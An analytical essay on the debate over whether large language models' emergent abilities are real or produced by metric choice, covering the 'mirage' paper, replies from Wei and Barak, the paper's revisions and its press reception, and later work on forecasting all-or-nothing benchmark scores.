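Most of the models that Wei and colleagues had discussed were private, so Schaeffer and colleagues used published results. They reasoned that if the jumps reflected real changes in the models' abilities, a task with a jump should show it under every reasonable metric. If the scoring produced the jumps, they should appear mostly under a few metrics.

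"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" used the emergence score, its name for BIG-bench's breakthroughness measure, to find jumps automatically. If four models of increasing size score 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent, the range is 85 points and the median step is 10, so the emergence score is 85 divided by 10, or 8.5.

By this measure, at most 5 of BIG-bench's 39 metrics showed possible emergence. Because a high score only suggests a jump, they also used the list that Wei had labeled by hand. There, emergent abilities appeared under 4 of the 39 metrics, and two of these, multiple-choice grade and exact string match, accounted for more than 92 percent of the cases. (The Stanford HAI article puts the total number of metrics at 29, apparently by mistake.)

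The series 5, 10, 20, 90 comes from the survey by Berti and colleagues, who used it to argue that the test was too strict. They said that Schaeffer and colleagues counted a result as emergent only if its score exceeded 100, and suggested that scores between 20 and 100 might reasonably count too. But the series itself scores only 8.5, which suggests that the measure is as much a problem as the threshold. The score divides by the median step, so it depends heavily on how flat the curve is before the jump. Models that get 5, 5.1, 5.2 and 16 percent on a task have an emergence score of 110, although the last one is still poor at it. The series that ends at 90 percent scores much lower because the earlier models were already improving.

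A lower threshold would probably add cases, and some might fall under other metrics. The 92 percent figure doesn't depend on the threshold, because it comes from Wei's labels. But it lacks a base rate. If most BIG-bench tasks use those two metrics anyway, most jumps will appear under them whatever the cause. systems-analysis.ru's *Big-Bench Hard*, which describes how researchers selected a set of difficult BIG-bench tasks, gives a rough idea of how common the two metrics are. At one stage 85 tasks remained, and 78 of them, also 92 percent, were suitable for scoring by multiple-choice accuracy or exact match.

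The comparison is loose, since the 85 tasks had already passed through other filters, and a task that suits one of these metrics may have used another. Still, it shows that the concentration of jumps on two metrics is weak evidence on its own. Schaeffer and colleagues made a better argument briefly, that the lack of jumps under the other metrics is informative because BIG-bench often scores the same task in several ways. Counting only tasks with at least one strict and one smooth metric would have tested this directly.

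Wei and colleagues had earlier rescored three tasks with metrics that give partial credit, including BLEU and ROUGE, and the jumps remained. But Schaeffer and colleagues found in simulations that these two metrics are also sharp. BLEU multiplies together the shares of matching one-, two-, three- and four-word runs, so an answer with no matching four-word run can score zero. Even a perfect three-word answer scores zero under the standard formula. The ROUGE variant ROUGE-L-Sum compares an answer with several reference texts and pools the matches, which favors models that already make few errors. In the simulations, raising the error rate per token from 5 to 10 percent made the score fall sharply. A jump under BLEU or ROUGE is therefore poor evidence against the mirage claim, which weakens both Wei and colleagues' check and Steinhardt's translation example.

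### LaMDA's answers under the Brier score

BIG-bench had published the outputs of Google's LaMDA models, so Schaeffer and colleagues could repeat the change of metric on multiple-choice questions. They picked tasks on which LaMDA's scores jumped under the multiple-choice grade metric, and the jumps disappeared when they rescored the same outputs with the Brier score.

The sample was very small. Berti and colleagues count three tasks and note that one of them, matching Swahili and English proverbs, did not jump under the original metric either. The other two, tested on one model family, show that multiple-choice scoring can produce a jump, but they provide little evidence of how many other jumps it produces. Later experiments on other tasks found jumps that remain under the Brier score or close variants of it.

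Brier scores can also improve smoothly if models become less overconfident as they grow, even if they know no more about the answers. Lower scores are better. A model that picks one of four options at random and puts all its confidence on it has an expected score of 1.5, while a model that spreads its confidence almost evenly scores about 0.75, although both are right a quarter of the time. Wei and colleagues had found that falling overconfidence explained part of the drop in LaMDA's loss, and it may explain part of the smooth improvement in Brier scores too.

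### Making jumps in image models

For the last test, Schaeffer and colleagues tried to create jumps in image models, which they chose because, as far as they knew, no one had observed abrupt abilities in them. In the Stanford HAI article, Schaeffer said this was because vision researchers don't use such harsh metrics.

They used three kinds of network:

- The simplest was a small convolutional network, a standard design for images, trained to recognize handwritten digits. Its accuracy on single digits rose steadily with the number of parameters. They then gave credit only if the network classified every digit in a group correctly, and the curve turned into a late, steep rise.
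- Autoencoders compress an image and then try to rebuild it. The average error of the rebuilt photographs fell smoothly as the networks grew. Schaeffer and colleagues replaced it with the share of images whose error was below a fixed cutoff, and for certain cutoffs this share jumped.
- Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, learned to classify handwritten characters in sequences of up to five. Accuracy on single characters increased with size, and a requirement to get every character right again produced a jump.

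The result of the digit experiment can be predicted almost entirely by arithmetic, without training a network. The digits in a group are separate test images, so the independence assumption holds far better for them than for the digits of a sum. A network that recognizes 90 percent of single digits will get all ten in a group of ten right about 35 percent of the time, and one that recognizes 99 percent will do so about 90 percent of the time.

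The experiments show that a metric alone can turn smooth improvement into a curve that looks like the published ones, but not that the published curves arose in the same way. Schaeffer and colleagues chose the group sizes and cutoffs to get a jump, while the researchers who reported jumps in language models had mostly used the usual metric for the task. A steep curve would appear whether or not the metric caused it, so telling the two cases apart requires a smoother measure of the same outputs, as in the GPT-3 and LaMDA tests.

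### How many jumps chance would produce

Schaeffer and colleagues also raised the problem of multiple comparisons, which is that anyone who examines enough curves will find some that jump by chance. They counted at least 220 tasks in BIG-bench, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families, and gave the total as about a million combinations, but those numbers multiply to 88,000. Even that is too high, because the whole benchmark has only 39 metrics and most of them apply to only a few tasks. A gender-bias score, for example, doesn't apply to a word puzzle.

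The argument does not depend on there being a million combinations. If one in a thousand jumped by luck, 88,000 combinations would contain about 88 false cases. But Schaeffer and colleagues did not estimate how often luck produces a jump, and wrote only that the chance of finding none "might be small".

Luck is a more plausible explanation when the test is short. On 32 questions with two options each, a model that guesses will get at least 22 right about one time in forty, which on a plot could pass for the start of an ability. A researcher with thousands of curves to choose from would find many like it. Luck cannot explain GPT-3's jump in three-digit addition, which OpenAI measured on 2,000 problems. It is also unlikely when several model families, tested separately, rise on the same task. The simplest check is to test the same models on new questions, since a lucky score will usually fall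 back to chance. Schaeffer and colleagues generated new questions for the two GPT-3 tasks, but most of the models on Wei's list were private, so they could not retest them.

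## May 2023 to early 2024: the first replies and the narrowing of the claim

Jason Wei, the first author of the 2022 paper on emergent abilities, replied to the mirage claim in May 2023 with *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a post on his website. He took the objections one at a time and tried to restate each in its strongest form. He thought they were worth discussing but that none convincingly debunked emergence.

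Wei gave four reasons why emergent abilities matter: they are hard to predict from smaller models; developers never specify them, because they train a model only to predict the next word; their full range is unknown, because nobody has tested every task; and larger models will probably have more of them. The mirage claim contradicts only the first reason. The second and third would hold even if every curve were smooth, so Wei could concede points about sharpness and still keep most of his reasons.

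### Whether a near miss counts

Wei accepted that some tasks that look emergent under exact match improve smoothly under another metric. He argued that the jump still matters, because for many tasks exact match measures what people want. Someone who asks ChatGPT for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but Wei thought that partial credit would be a poor measure of the ability to add, and that any rule for awarding it would be arbitrary. He added that researchers in effect optimize whatever a benchmark rewards, so benchmarks should reward the behavior people care about.

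Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, published in February 2024, used almost the same example to make the opposite point. It argued that 376 seems a much more accurate answer to 100 + 278 than −9.34. The two sides agreed about the facts but disagreed about whether a near miss is a sign of the ability or just another wrong answer.

In an April 2024 interview with AIhub about the paper by Schaeffer and colleagues, Miranda defended partial credit by comparing models to students. A high-school student who forgets to carry a one still gets some credit, because nobody concludes from one mistake that the student can't do math. But a teacher can usually tell from the student's written steps whether the student knows the method. Token edit distance uses only the final string and ignores the size of the error, so Wei can fairly call that metric arbitrary.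 The objection is weaker against the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer, because that measure needs no rule for scoring near misses.

Wei made a larger concession about surrogate metrics, his term for smooth scores that stand in for the all-or-nothing score. He said that finding one would be "very significant" if it let researchers predict the score they really wanted, but he had seen no substantial evidence that any surrogate could do this. His own team's comparison of loss and error rate had not made such predictions possible.

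He sketched a forecast in which a researcher would measure the loss and accuracy of several small models, extrapolate the loss to a larger model, and then convert that loss into an accuracy. The conversion is the difficult step because the small models all have accuracies near chance, so they provide little data on the part of the curve where accuracy rises.

The formula in the mirage paper is one possible way to convert per-token loss into accuracy. Suppose that three small models have losses of 1.2, 0.9 and 0.7 per token on five-token answers. The formula puts their accuracies at about 0.2, 1 and 3 percent. If the next model is expected to have a loss of 0.22, its accuracy should be about 33 percent. Schaeffer and colleagues had not tried such a forecast, and Wei called it an open question whether one would work. Several teams worked on that question over the next three years.

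Commenters discussing Schaeffer and colleagues' paper on the forum LessWrong arrived at much the same test. One wrote that if extrapolating a smooth surrogate metric could predict whether a model still in training would gain a capability, then the emergence of that capability was a mirage. Another complained that anyone can find a metric that removes a jump once the jump is known, and asked how a forecaster would choose one beforehand.

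A defender of the paper answered that partial credit is an obvious idea, and predicted that edit distance and the Brier score would keep showing gradual progress on most benchmarks. A critic in the same thread asked what the metrics had successfully predicted in the two and a half years since they were proposed. This was a different standard, because a metric could produce smooth curves on every new benchmark, as the defender expected, and still not help anyone forecast when a model will start getting answers exactly right.

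Forecasting matters most for dangerous abilities. One commenter pointed out that people might be safe with an AI that could design 90 percent of a pathogen but not with one that could design all of it. The commenter therefore wanted to find smooth measures that correlate with the dangerous ability, since an all-or-nothing measure would give no warning.

### Jumps that Wei did not attribute to scoring

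Wei also argued that smoothness on some tasks does not imply smoothness on all of them, using two of the LaMDA tasks from the 2022 paper as examples. He granted that the loss on modified arithmetic was slightly smoother than the error rate. But on transliteration from the International Phonetic Alphabet, the loss itself had a large kink that broke the trend and would have been hard to predict.

This kink is Wei's best evidence against the mirage claim, because the derivation by Schaeffer and colleagues assumes a smooth loss. But one kink in one model family can't show how often kinks occur. Wei also repeated the 2022 paper's check with partial-credit metrics, which is weaker evidence because some of those metrics are sharp themselves.

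He then turned to tasks on which performance worsens over several model sizes before suddenly improving, citing examples from papers on U-shaped scaling and on GPT-4. He doubted that any change of metric or plot would make such a curve look smooth or predictable. The formula for written answers can't produce this shape if the loss on the correct answer falls with every increase in size, because the predicted accuracy can then only rise.

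As models get larger, multiple-choice accuracy can fall and then recover even while the probability of the correct answer keeps rising. The table gives invented probabilities for one question at four model sizes.

| Model | Correct option | Most tempting wrong option | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 0.10 | 0.08 | 1 |
| Second | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Third | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Largest | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1 |

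A researcher who tracked only the probability of the correct option would see steady improvement and would not foresee the fall in accuracy. Extending the accuracy curve from the first three models would lead a researcher to expect the largest model to fail. U-shaped curves are therefore good evidence that scores can be hard to predict, whether or not the underlying probabilities change suddenly.

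Wei's last example was chain-of-thought prompting, which gives worse results than direct answering in small models and much better results in large ones. He suggested that small models cannot sustain a long chain of reasoning and that the failed attempt interferes with their answers.

The reversal can occur without a jump in either method's scores. Suppose direct answers score 4, 6, 8 and 10 percent at four model sizes, and answers with written reasoning score 2, 5, 9 and 14 percent. Both curves are gradual, but the technique goes from harmful to helpful between the second and third sizes. The mirage paper's formula also predicts a steep rise in a model's score if it has to get every step of its reasoning right. Chain-of-thought prompting still supports Wei's more general point that people can use large models in ways that don't work with small ones.

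### Axes and missing models

Other critics had argued that the jumps look sudden because the horizontal axis is logarithmic, and that a linear axis would make the curves smooth. Wei replotted a curve from the 2022 paper on a linear axis and found that the spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters was still there, though harder to read.

That result depends on where the rise occurs. On a linear axis from zero to GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, the step from 6.7 to 13 billion takes up less than 4 percent of the width. On a logarithmic axis that starts at the smallest GPT-3 model, it takes up about 9 percent, so this rise looks steeper on the linear axis. GPT-3's jump in three-digit addition between 13 and 175 billion parameters looks gentler on the linear axis, which spreads it over 93 percent of the width.

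Wei defended the logarithmic axis by arguing that developers increase model size by multiplication. This seems a good reason, since forecasters usually want to know how performance will change the next time developers multiply the size.

Wei also tried a logarithmic vertical axis. Accuracy is often zero, which has no logarithm, so he proposed plotting the error rate instead and said the curve kept its shape. But this plot hides the improvement the critics were talking about. When accuracy rises from 0.1 to 1 percent, the error rate falls only from 99.9 to 99 percent, too small a change to see. Schaeffer and colleagues had plotted accuracy itself in their longer GPT-3 tests. Wei does not discuss those tests in his post.

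The last objection about plots was that they included too few models. Critics said accuracy would rise continuously if enough intermediate sizes were tested, since no one expects adding one parameter to a model with 1,000,000 to take it from random guessing to 90 percent accuracy. Wei called this reasonable in theory, but replied that a curve that is smooth close up can still be flat below some size and rise above it, and that extending the flat part would not predict the rise.

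He also accepted the linguist Tal Linzen's point that the 2022 definition is trivially true unless it specifies how small the small models may be, since a model with one or two parameters lacks almost every ability. Wei agreed that a threshold could be useful, but doubted that many people were making this complaint.

Wei's remaining claim no longer required an instantaneous jump, only one that researchers could not forecast. He noted that OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's loss on some evaluations from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute, while other behaviors are unpredictable even from models with half the compute, a difference he called "night and day". He did not name a behavior of the second kind, and his argument depends on the small models' scores being truly flat, which the longer GPT-3 tests put in doubt.

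### Barak's hurdle

In *Emergent abilities and grokking* (December 2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak asked whether emergence was "Fundamental, Mirage, or both?" and argued for something close to both. He compared a language model to an athlete learning to jump over a one-meter hurdle. The athlete's jumps get steadily higher with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply once the jumps approach one meter.

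Suppose, for illustration, that the athlete's jumps vary around their average with a standard deviation of 5 centimeters. The athlete then clears the hurdle about 2 percent of the time at an average of 90 centimeters, 16 percent at 95, 50 percent at 100, 84 percent at 105, and 98 percent at 110. A coach who recorded only successes would see almost no change during the months when the average rose from 60 to 90 centimeters, but could estimate when the successes would begin by measuring heights instead.

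So far this supports the mirage claim, and Barak praised the paper. But he didn't think all emergent abilities were mirages, because many real tasks, especially reasoning tasks, require a model to get several steps right in a row. One error in a long chain of thought can make everything after it wrong. He compared this to tossing several coins that must all land heads.

Barak uses the same arithmetic as Schaeffer and colleagues, who concluded that the researcher's metric produces the jump. He argues that the task itself often requires every step to be right, so a researcher can't remove the jump without changing what counts as doing the task.

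A forecaster could still do what the second coach does, given the right quantity to measure. Barak answered that people often do not know how to break a complex task into simpler, predictable parts, especially before anyone has solved it. Even someone who could predict a model's loss exactly might not be able to tell which tasks it would solve that a model with a tenth of the compute could not. The hurdle example makes forecasting look easier than it is, because the coach knows how high the bar is and that height is what matters. For a task such as finding security flaws in software, nobody knows what to measure or what level is needed.

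Barak also described an experiment in which partial credit would not help. He and his colleagues trained networks to learn parities. In the usual version of this task, the network is given a string of bits and must determine whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even, without being told which positions count. Both the error rate and the loss fell abruptly during training. Only the network's weights on the relevant positions grew gradually.

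Partial knowledge doesn't help a network predict a parity. If four positions count and the network has found three, the fourth is equally likely to make the total odd or even, so the network can do no better than guess. The gradual progress is in the network's weights and doesn't appear in its answers. This goes beyond the mirage claim, which was that the outputs improve smoothly and a harsh metric hides it. However, the experiment tracked a network during training and did not compare models of different sizes, so it shows that a hidden build-up can happen, but not that it explains the published jumps.

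Two researchers interviewed by Quanta Magazine had related doubts. Tianshi Li of Northeastern University noted that the mirage paper doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will show abrupt improvement, or when. "So in that sense, these abilities are still unpredictable," she said. This is a fair criticism of what the paper demonstrated. Its formula does imply which metrics should improve abruptly, but predicting when they will do so also requires a forecast of the loss on that particular task.

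Alex Tamkin of Anthropic said the paper had separated the parts of multistep tasks well but was "not the full story". Tamkin read the literature as showing that some jumps remain even on one-step tasks or with continuous metrics. If that is right, neither Barak's coins nor the formula can explain every jump. The article gave no examples, but the kink in LaMDA's transliteration loss would be one, and later experiments provided others.

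### A different explanation: in-context learning

Later in 2023, Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues made a separate argument against emergence that did not rely on metrics. *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* argued that tests of emergent abilities mix the ability they are supposed to measure with in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from a few solved examples in the prompt. If larger models are better at using examples, their scores could rise on dozens of tasks at once without the models gaining dozens of new abilities.

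The dispute here is over what the curves measure, not the curves themselves. The GPT-3 rescoring in the mirage paper can't settle it, because every prompt in that experiment contained two solved examples. Schaeffer and colleagues challenged Wei's claim that abilities are unpredictable, whereas Lu and colleagues challenged the claim that models acquire a large and unknown range of separate abilities that nobody trained them to have.

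In-context learning may itself be an emergent ability. If so, the argument reduces many jumps to one but does not eliminate that one. The Decoder's news report on the mirage paper, *AI's most puzzling aspect has just been challenged*, had already named in-context learning as a possible emergent ability that Schaeffer and colleagues did not examine.

### How the mirage paper changed

While these replies appeared, Schaeffer and colleagues revised their paper. The first version became public in April 2023, though they wrote when announcing it that they had meant to keep it private for another couple of weeks. A second version followed in May, and the final one appeared in December at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

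The paper's central statement changed slightly between April and May. The April wording, quoted by The Decoder, listed three causes of the mirage: the metric, too little test data, and too few large models. From May onward, the statement listed only the first two, though the paper still included the third where it explains the formula.

Schaeffer and colleagues made larger changes for the conference. The table compares the May wording with the final one.

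| Subject | May 2023 | NeurIPS, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Role of metric choice | "likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities" | "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities" |
| Abilities reported earlier | "might likely be a mirage" | "some" of them "appear to be mirages" |
| Jumps when loss follows a single power law | "are induced by the researcher" | "can be induced by the researcher" |
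| GPT-3's arithmetic | metric choice is "the source of emergent abilities" | metric choice can explain "the observation of emergent abilities" |

The claim in the first row narrowed the most. In May, it was that the metric probably explained all the reported jumps, and by December it was only that the metric possibly explained some of them. The evidence had hardly changed, but the later wording fits it much better. Two arithmetic tasks, a few LaMDA tasks and a count of metrics could not show that scoring caused every jump.

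Schaeffer and colleagues also became more open to rival explanations. Caballero and colleagues had proposed that performance follows a power law with one or more breaks, points where the rate of improvement changes. On that view, some jumps are real. In May, Schaeffer and colleagues only contrasted this idea with their own. In the final version, they added that "both explanations could be true", since some abilities might appear abruptly while others only seem to because of the metric. The kink in LaMDA's transliteration loss looks like such a break.

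They treated a second theory the same way. Michaud and colleagues had suggested that language modeling consists of many discrete subtasks, which they called quanta, and that larger networks learn more of them. A network could do a task that needs several quanta only once it had learned them all, much as Barak's coins must all land heads. The May version dismissed this theory in one sentence, saying that it depended on strong assumptions about the data. The final version described it at some length and called it a very interesting hypothesis that deserved more study.

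A new limitations section included a disclaimer that nothing in the paper should be read as claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities. The May version had the same disclaimer in its discussion, but it now came with the narrower statement about "some" earlier claims. The section also included the limitation that the authors could not test PaLM, Gopher and Chinchilla because those models were private.

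The third limitation resembles Wei's argument about exact match. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences, and that they knew of no studies on whether human judgment has thresholds. If people see no value in an answer until it is completely right, the jump in usefulness is real for them, however smoothly the probabilities change. The revised discussion also tied the choice of metric to the purpose. Smooth metrics are probably better for forecasting, and anyone who prefers a strict metric may need a lot of test data.

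Not every revision was a retreat. The simulations showing that BLEU is a sharp metric appeared only in the final version.

The title stayed the same, and other passages were as strong as before. The abstract still attributed emergent abilities to the researcher's choice of metric rather than to fundamental changes in models with scale, though the abilities now "disappear" under other metrics, where in April they had "evaporated". Schaeffer and colleagues still wrote that three factors could "fully" explain sharp and unpredictable changes. The December abstract made much the same claim as April's, and readers had to reach the limitations to find a considerably weaker one.

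The paper gives no reason for these changes. They might reflect peer review, the public replies or the authors' own second thoughts. Wei and the Stanford team both thanked Tatsunori Hashimoto, a Stanford professor, for discussing their work, so each side had some knowledge of the other's arguments.

### Headlines and an award

The public heard mostly the stronger version. Stanford HAI's article of May 8, 2023, turned the paper's question into a statement in its headline and quoted Schaeffer as saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The article linked this to an open letter in which more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments, partly because of unpredictable "emergent capabilities". It suggested that people could perhaps set that concern aside.

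Vice covered the paper in a similar way in *Scary Emergent AI Abilities Are Just a Mirage Produced by Researchers*. The paper's authors told Vice in a joint email that many people imagine small models as completely unable to do a task and larger ones as suddenly very good at it, which "suggests cause for concern". The Decoder was more careful, repeating the authors' warning that they had not ruled out emergent abilities and asking whether some might already exist.

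In December, NeurIPS gave the paper one of its two outstanding paper awards in the main track, in a year with 13,300 submissions. *Announcing the NeurIPS 2023 Paper Awards* (Globerson, Saenko and colleagues, 2023) printed the older abstract, in which "alleged emergent abilities evaporate", although the paper had by then narrowed its claim.

Quanta's headline was a question, and the text quoted several skeptics. Koyejo, the mirage paper's senior author, said in the article only that strong claims of emergence "have as much to do with" measurement as with what the models are doing. When Wired republished the article in March 2024, the headline became a statement, *Large Language Models’ Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*.

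The paper was also cited in an argument about safety. In *Why Science Fiction Scenarios of AI’s Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the author cited it while arguing that people would notice well in advance if AI were learning to deceive them deliberately. The author compared this to two small children whose attempt at deception during hide-and-seek was easy to see through. The paper's experiments don't support such a broad conclusion, since none of them tested deception.

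Some readers thought the authors had invited this reception. A commenter on LessWrong agreed that many claims of emergence were overrated but called the title and abstract "overclaiming clickbait", arguing that small models plainly cannot use chain-of-thought prompting or learn from examples the way large ones do. Another defended the paper as an attempt to make unpredictable abilities more predictable, "despite the provocative title".

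Miranda was more measured in the AIhub interview than Schaeffer had been a year earlier, and described the jump as "a big function of the metric". He advised researchers to look for metrics that stay close to what they care about without having sharp thresholds, which is nearly what Wei had asked for in May 2023. Miranda also regretted that some work in the field was overhyped and hoped the paper would make people more skeptical of what they read.

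The short version of the claim was still in use long after the first round of press coverage. In March 2026, slides for a Stanford reading group listed the question "Is this real?" under the heading of emergent abilities and summarized Schaeffer and colleagues' answer as "no".

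## 2023 to 2026: the question becomes whether jumps can be predicted

Wei had said that a smooth substitute metric would matter if it could predict the score people wanted. Over the next three years, researchers who believed in the jumps and those who doubted them worked on much the same problem, forecasting a large model's all-or-nothing score from small models' results.

Predicting a jump is easier if small models already get some answers right, because forecasters can extend the trend. OpenAI had done this for GPT-4, using models with a thousandth of its compute to predict its success on some coding problems, though it did not publish the method in detail. If every small model is still at chance, there is no visible trend to extend.

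### Sampling until a small model succeeds

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had shown that a model that scores zero on a short test can score above zero on a longer one. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, got the same effect without writing new questions. Their method, PassUntil, has a model answer the same question repeatedly, up to 100,000 times, until one or two answers pass. The score is the number of passes divided by the number of attempts, so one pass in 2,000 attempts gives a score of 0.05 percent.

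They agreed with the mirage paper that poor resolution hides progress in small models. But they argued that changing the metric doesn't help forecasters predict the sudden rise in exact match, the score evaluators care about. So they kept the all-or-nothing score and measured it at a finer resolution.

Their forecasts rest on nearly the same formula as the mirage claim:

success rate = e^(−c / N^a)

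where N is the number of parameters, and c and a are constants for the task. If a forecaster plots log(−log(success rate)) against log N, the formula gives a straight line that can be extended to larger models.

Hu and colleagues trained models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters and used them to forecast the results of a model with 2.4 billion. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, they forecast a success rate of 5.987 percent, and the model reached 5.990. They fitted a separate curve to each problem, using the loss on the reference solution for problems that small models almost never solved. A single curve for the whole test would have given 6.55 percent. The same method was less accurate on a BIG-bench task in which the model names the film described by a string of emoji. There the forecast was 0.31 percent, and the model reached 0.26.

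The forecasts did not reach far. Because the team increased the training data in proportion to model size, the largest run took only about 2.6 times as much compute as the one before it. All the success rates were 6 percent or lower, so none of the forecasts covered the steep part of a curve. An estimate based on a single success is also rough. If the true rate is one in a thousand, a model will succeed within its first 100 attempts about 10 percent of the time, and the estimate will then be at least ten times too high.

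Hu and colleagues also found curves that their formula could not fit. They tested eight tasks in which a model must pick up an unusual rule from a few examples. On five of them, success rose faster than the formula allows, which they called "accelerated emergence". These curves were smooth, but extending the line from the smallest models would have given forecasts that were too low.

Multistep reasoning doesn't seem to explain the acceleration. Hu and colleagues proved that if each step follows the formula, success on the whole chain improves more slowly than the formula predicts, because the hardest step eventually limits it. They suggested instead that a model may contain several mechanisms for the same task, and that a faster-improving one takes over as models grow. This explanation matched the curves better, but they fitted it after the fact, used only 20 questions per task, and called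 their check of the idea superficial.

### From loss to a multiple-choice score

PassUntil doesn't work for multiple-choice questions, because a model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, which hides any small gain. In June 2024, Schaeffer, his two co-authors on the mirage paper and six others posted a follow-up about multiple-choice tests. They started from the fact that developers can predict loss but not benchmark scores, and looked for the step at which the predictability disappears.

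They divided the calculation into four quantities:

1. the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct option, which is the negative of the loss on that question
2. the probability itself
3. the correct option's share of the total probability given to the available options
4. the final score, such as accuracy or the Brier score

They tested five families of open models, none with more than 13 billion parameters, on twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the rank correlation between each quantity and training compute within a family. A correlation of 1 would mean every increase in compute improved the result.

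About 90 percent of the questions on ARC Challenge, a school science benchmark, had a correlation above 0.75 for the log probability. Converting the log probability to a probability didn't change the correlations, because it leaves the models in the same order. But for the correct option's share, only about 40 percent of the questions had a correlation that high. Using the Brier score made little further difference, while using accuracy lowered the correlations again. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

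Much of the predictability therefore disappeared at the third step, where the wrong options enter the calculation, before anyone applied an all-or-nothing metric. In all three cases in the table, the correct option has a probability of 0.40 and a loss of 0.92. The first two follow an example by Schaeffer and colleagues. In the third, the model gives the remaining probability to text that is not one of the options.

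| Probabilities of the three wrong options | Correct option's share | Brier score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 1 |
| 0.60, 0, 0 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0 |
| 0.10, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 1 |

Even a perfect forecast of the loss on this question would not distinguish these cases. The first two rows also show why the Brier score doesn't solve the problem. Even when the correct option's probability stays the same, the score depends on how the model divides the rest among the wrong options.

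Schaeffer and colleagues argued that such differences don't cancel out over a long test. Suppose the correct option has a probability of 0.30 on each of two questions. If the strongest wrong option has 0.25 both times, the model gets both questions right. If it has 0.10 on one question and 0.40 on the other, the average is still 0.25, but the model gets only one right. A forecaster would therefore need to predict the probabilities of the wrong options on each question. The probabilities of right and wrong options tended to rise together as compute increased, which gave the team some hope. But for any given probability of the correct option, the probabilities of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

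With these findings, Schaeffer and his colleagues conceded a good deal to Wei. In 2023, switching to the Brier score had made LaMDA's jumps disappear, and Schaeffer had said that people should be able to see artificial general intelligence coming. A year later, they called smooth metrics like the Brier score "insufficient for recovering predictability". In reviewing earlier work, they also acknowledged reports that some jumps remain under such metrics, and the argument that all-or-nothing scores often best reflect real usefulness.

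They did not withdraw the mirage claim, and they still wrote that the choice of metric and too little data can produce unpredictable changes. But the 2024 results make it hard to defend treating "smooth" and "predictable" as nearly the same, as the 2023 paper often did.

The 2024 study describes correlations among existing models on multiple-choice tests only, and it contains no forecasts. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged these limits and endorsed backtesting, in which a forecaster sets aside the larger models' results and tries to predict them from those of the smaller models.

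### Forecasts checked against larger models

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto made forecasts of this kind in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). They used 77 public models from 21 families and trained none of their own. They pooled the families because a single one usually has only three to five sizes, too few to tell a steep curve from a jump.

Compute is a poor common scale for comparing model families, because some perform much better than others with the same amount. Ruan and colleagues instead used scores on eight standard benchmarks. They used principal component analysis to reduce the eight scores to three numbers per model, which kept about 97 percent of the variation between models. The first number, a rough measure of general ability, accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variation. Within each family, it rose in a straight line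 with the logarithm of compute. They then fitted an S-shaped curve that converts the three numbers into a score on the task of interest.

In most tests, they fitted the curve to 47 weaker models and checked it on 30 stronger ones. Four of the tasks were on Wei's list of emergent abilities: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, word unscrambling and answering questions in Persian. Performance on all four followed a smooth but steep curve. Data from models that scored only slightly above chance was often enough to forecast where the steep part would be.

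Ruan and colleagues published their formulas in May 2024. That September they tested them on 20 newer models, including one with 405 billion parameters, and the forecasts held up. This is a good answer to the complaint that anyone can find a smooth metric once a jump is known, because they had fixed the formulas in advance and were predicting ordinary accuracy scores.

The method has a serious drawback for a developer deciding whether to train a large model, though, because each forecast starts from that model's own scores on other benchmarks, which nobody has until the model exists. The developer would first have to forecast those scores from compute. When Ruan and colleagues used training compute directly, their forecasts were much worse, probably because the same amount of compute produces different levels of ability in different model families. Their results are stronger evidence that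 "emergent" abilities rise together with ordinary ones than that anyone can predict them before training.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, took on the harder problem, in which every available model is still at chance. They found that finetuning, or further training on examples of the task, makes the rise begin in weaker models. More examples bring it forward further. They described the effect with the formula

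E = k × (log D)^α + C

where E is the training loss at which performance starts to rise, D is the number of finetuning examples, and k, α and C are constants. After fitting the formula to finetuned models, they set D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. The result is a forecast of where the rise will begin without finetuning.

Snell and colleagues fitted the formula to checkpoints saved while training a 3-billion-parameter model, then checked it on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four benchmarks, the forecast loss was within 0.1 of the true one. They then left out the later checkpoints to see how early a forecast would still work. They could forecast the rise on MMLU using models trained with 4.3 times less compute than the first model to show it, and on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, with 3.9 times less. The figure was only 2.3 for a grammar test and 1.9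 for a test of common sense. They acknowledged that this fell far short of OpenAI's thousandfold lead with GPT-4 on the easier problem.

An error of 0.1 in the loss can also mean a large difference in model size. Snell and colleagues applied their method to Meta's Llama 2 models and a hard programming benchmark that all three sizes almost completely failed. They forecast that success would begin at a loss about 0.15 below that of the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters. They estimated that a model would need about 325 billion parameters to reach that loss, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. They had no larger Llama 2 model on which to check the forecast.

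### How often simple trends hold

Successful forecasts on a few chosen tasks don't show how often forecasting works. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported predictable scaling. Only 18 of them, or 39 percent, showed a simple relationship in which the score follows a straight line once the loss is suitably transformed. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, changed direction, was too noisy, showed no trend, or rose suddenly at larger scales.

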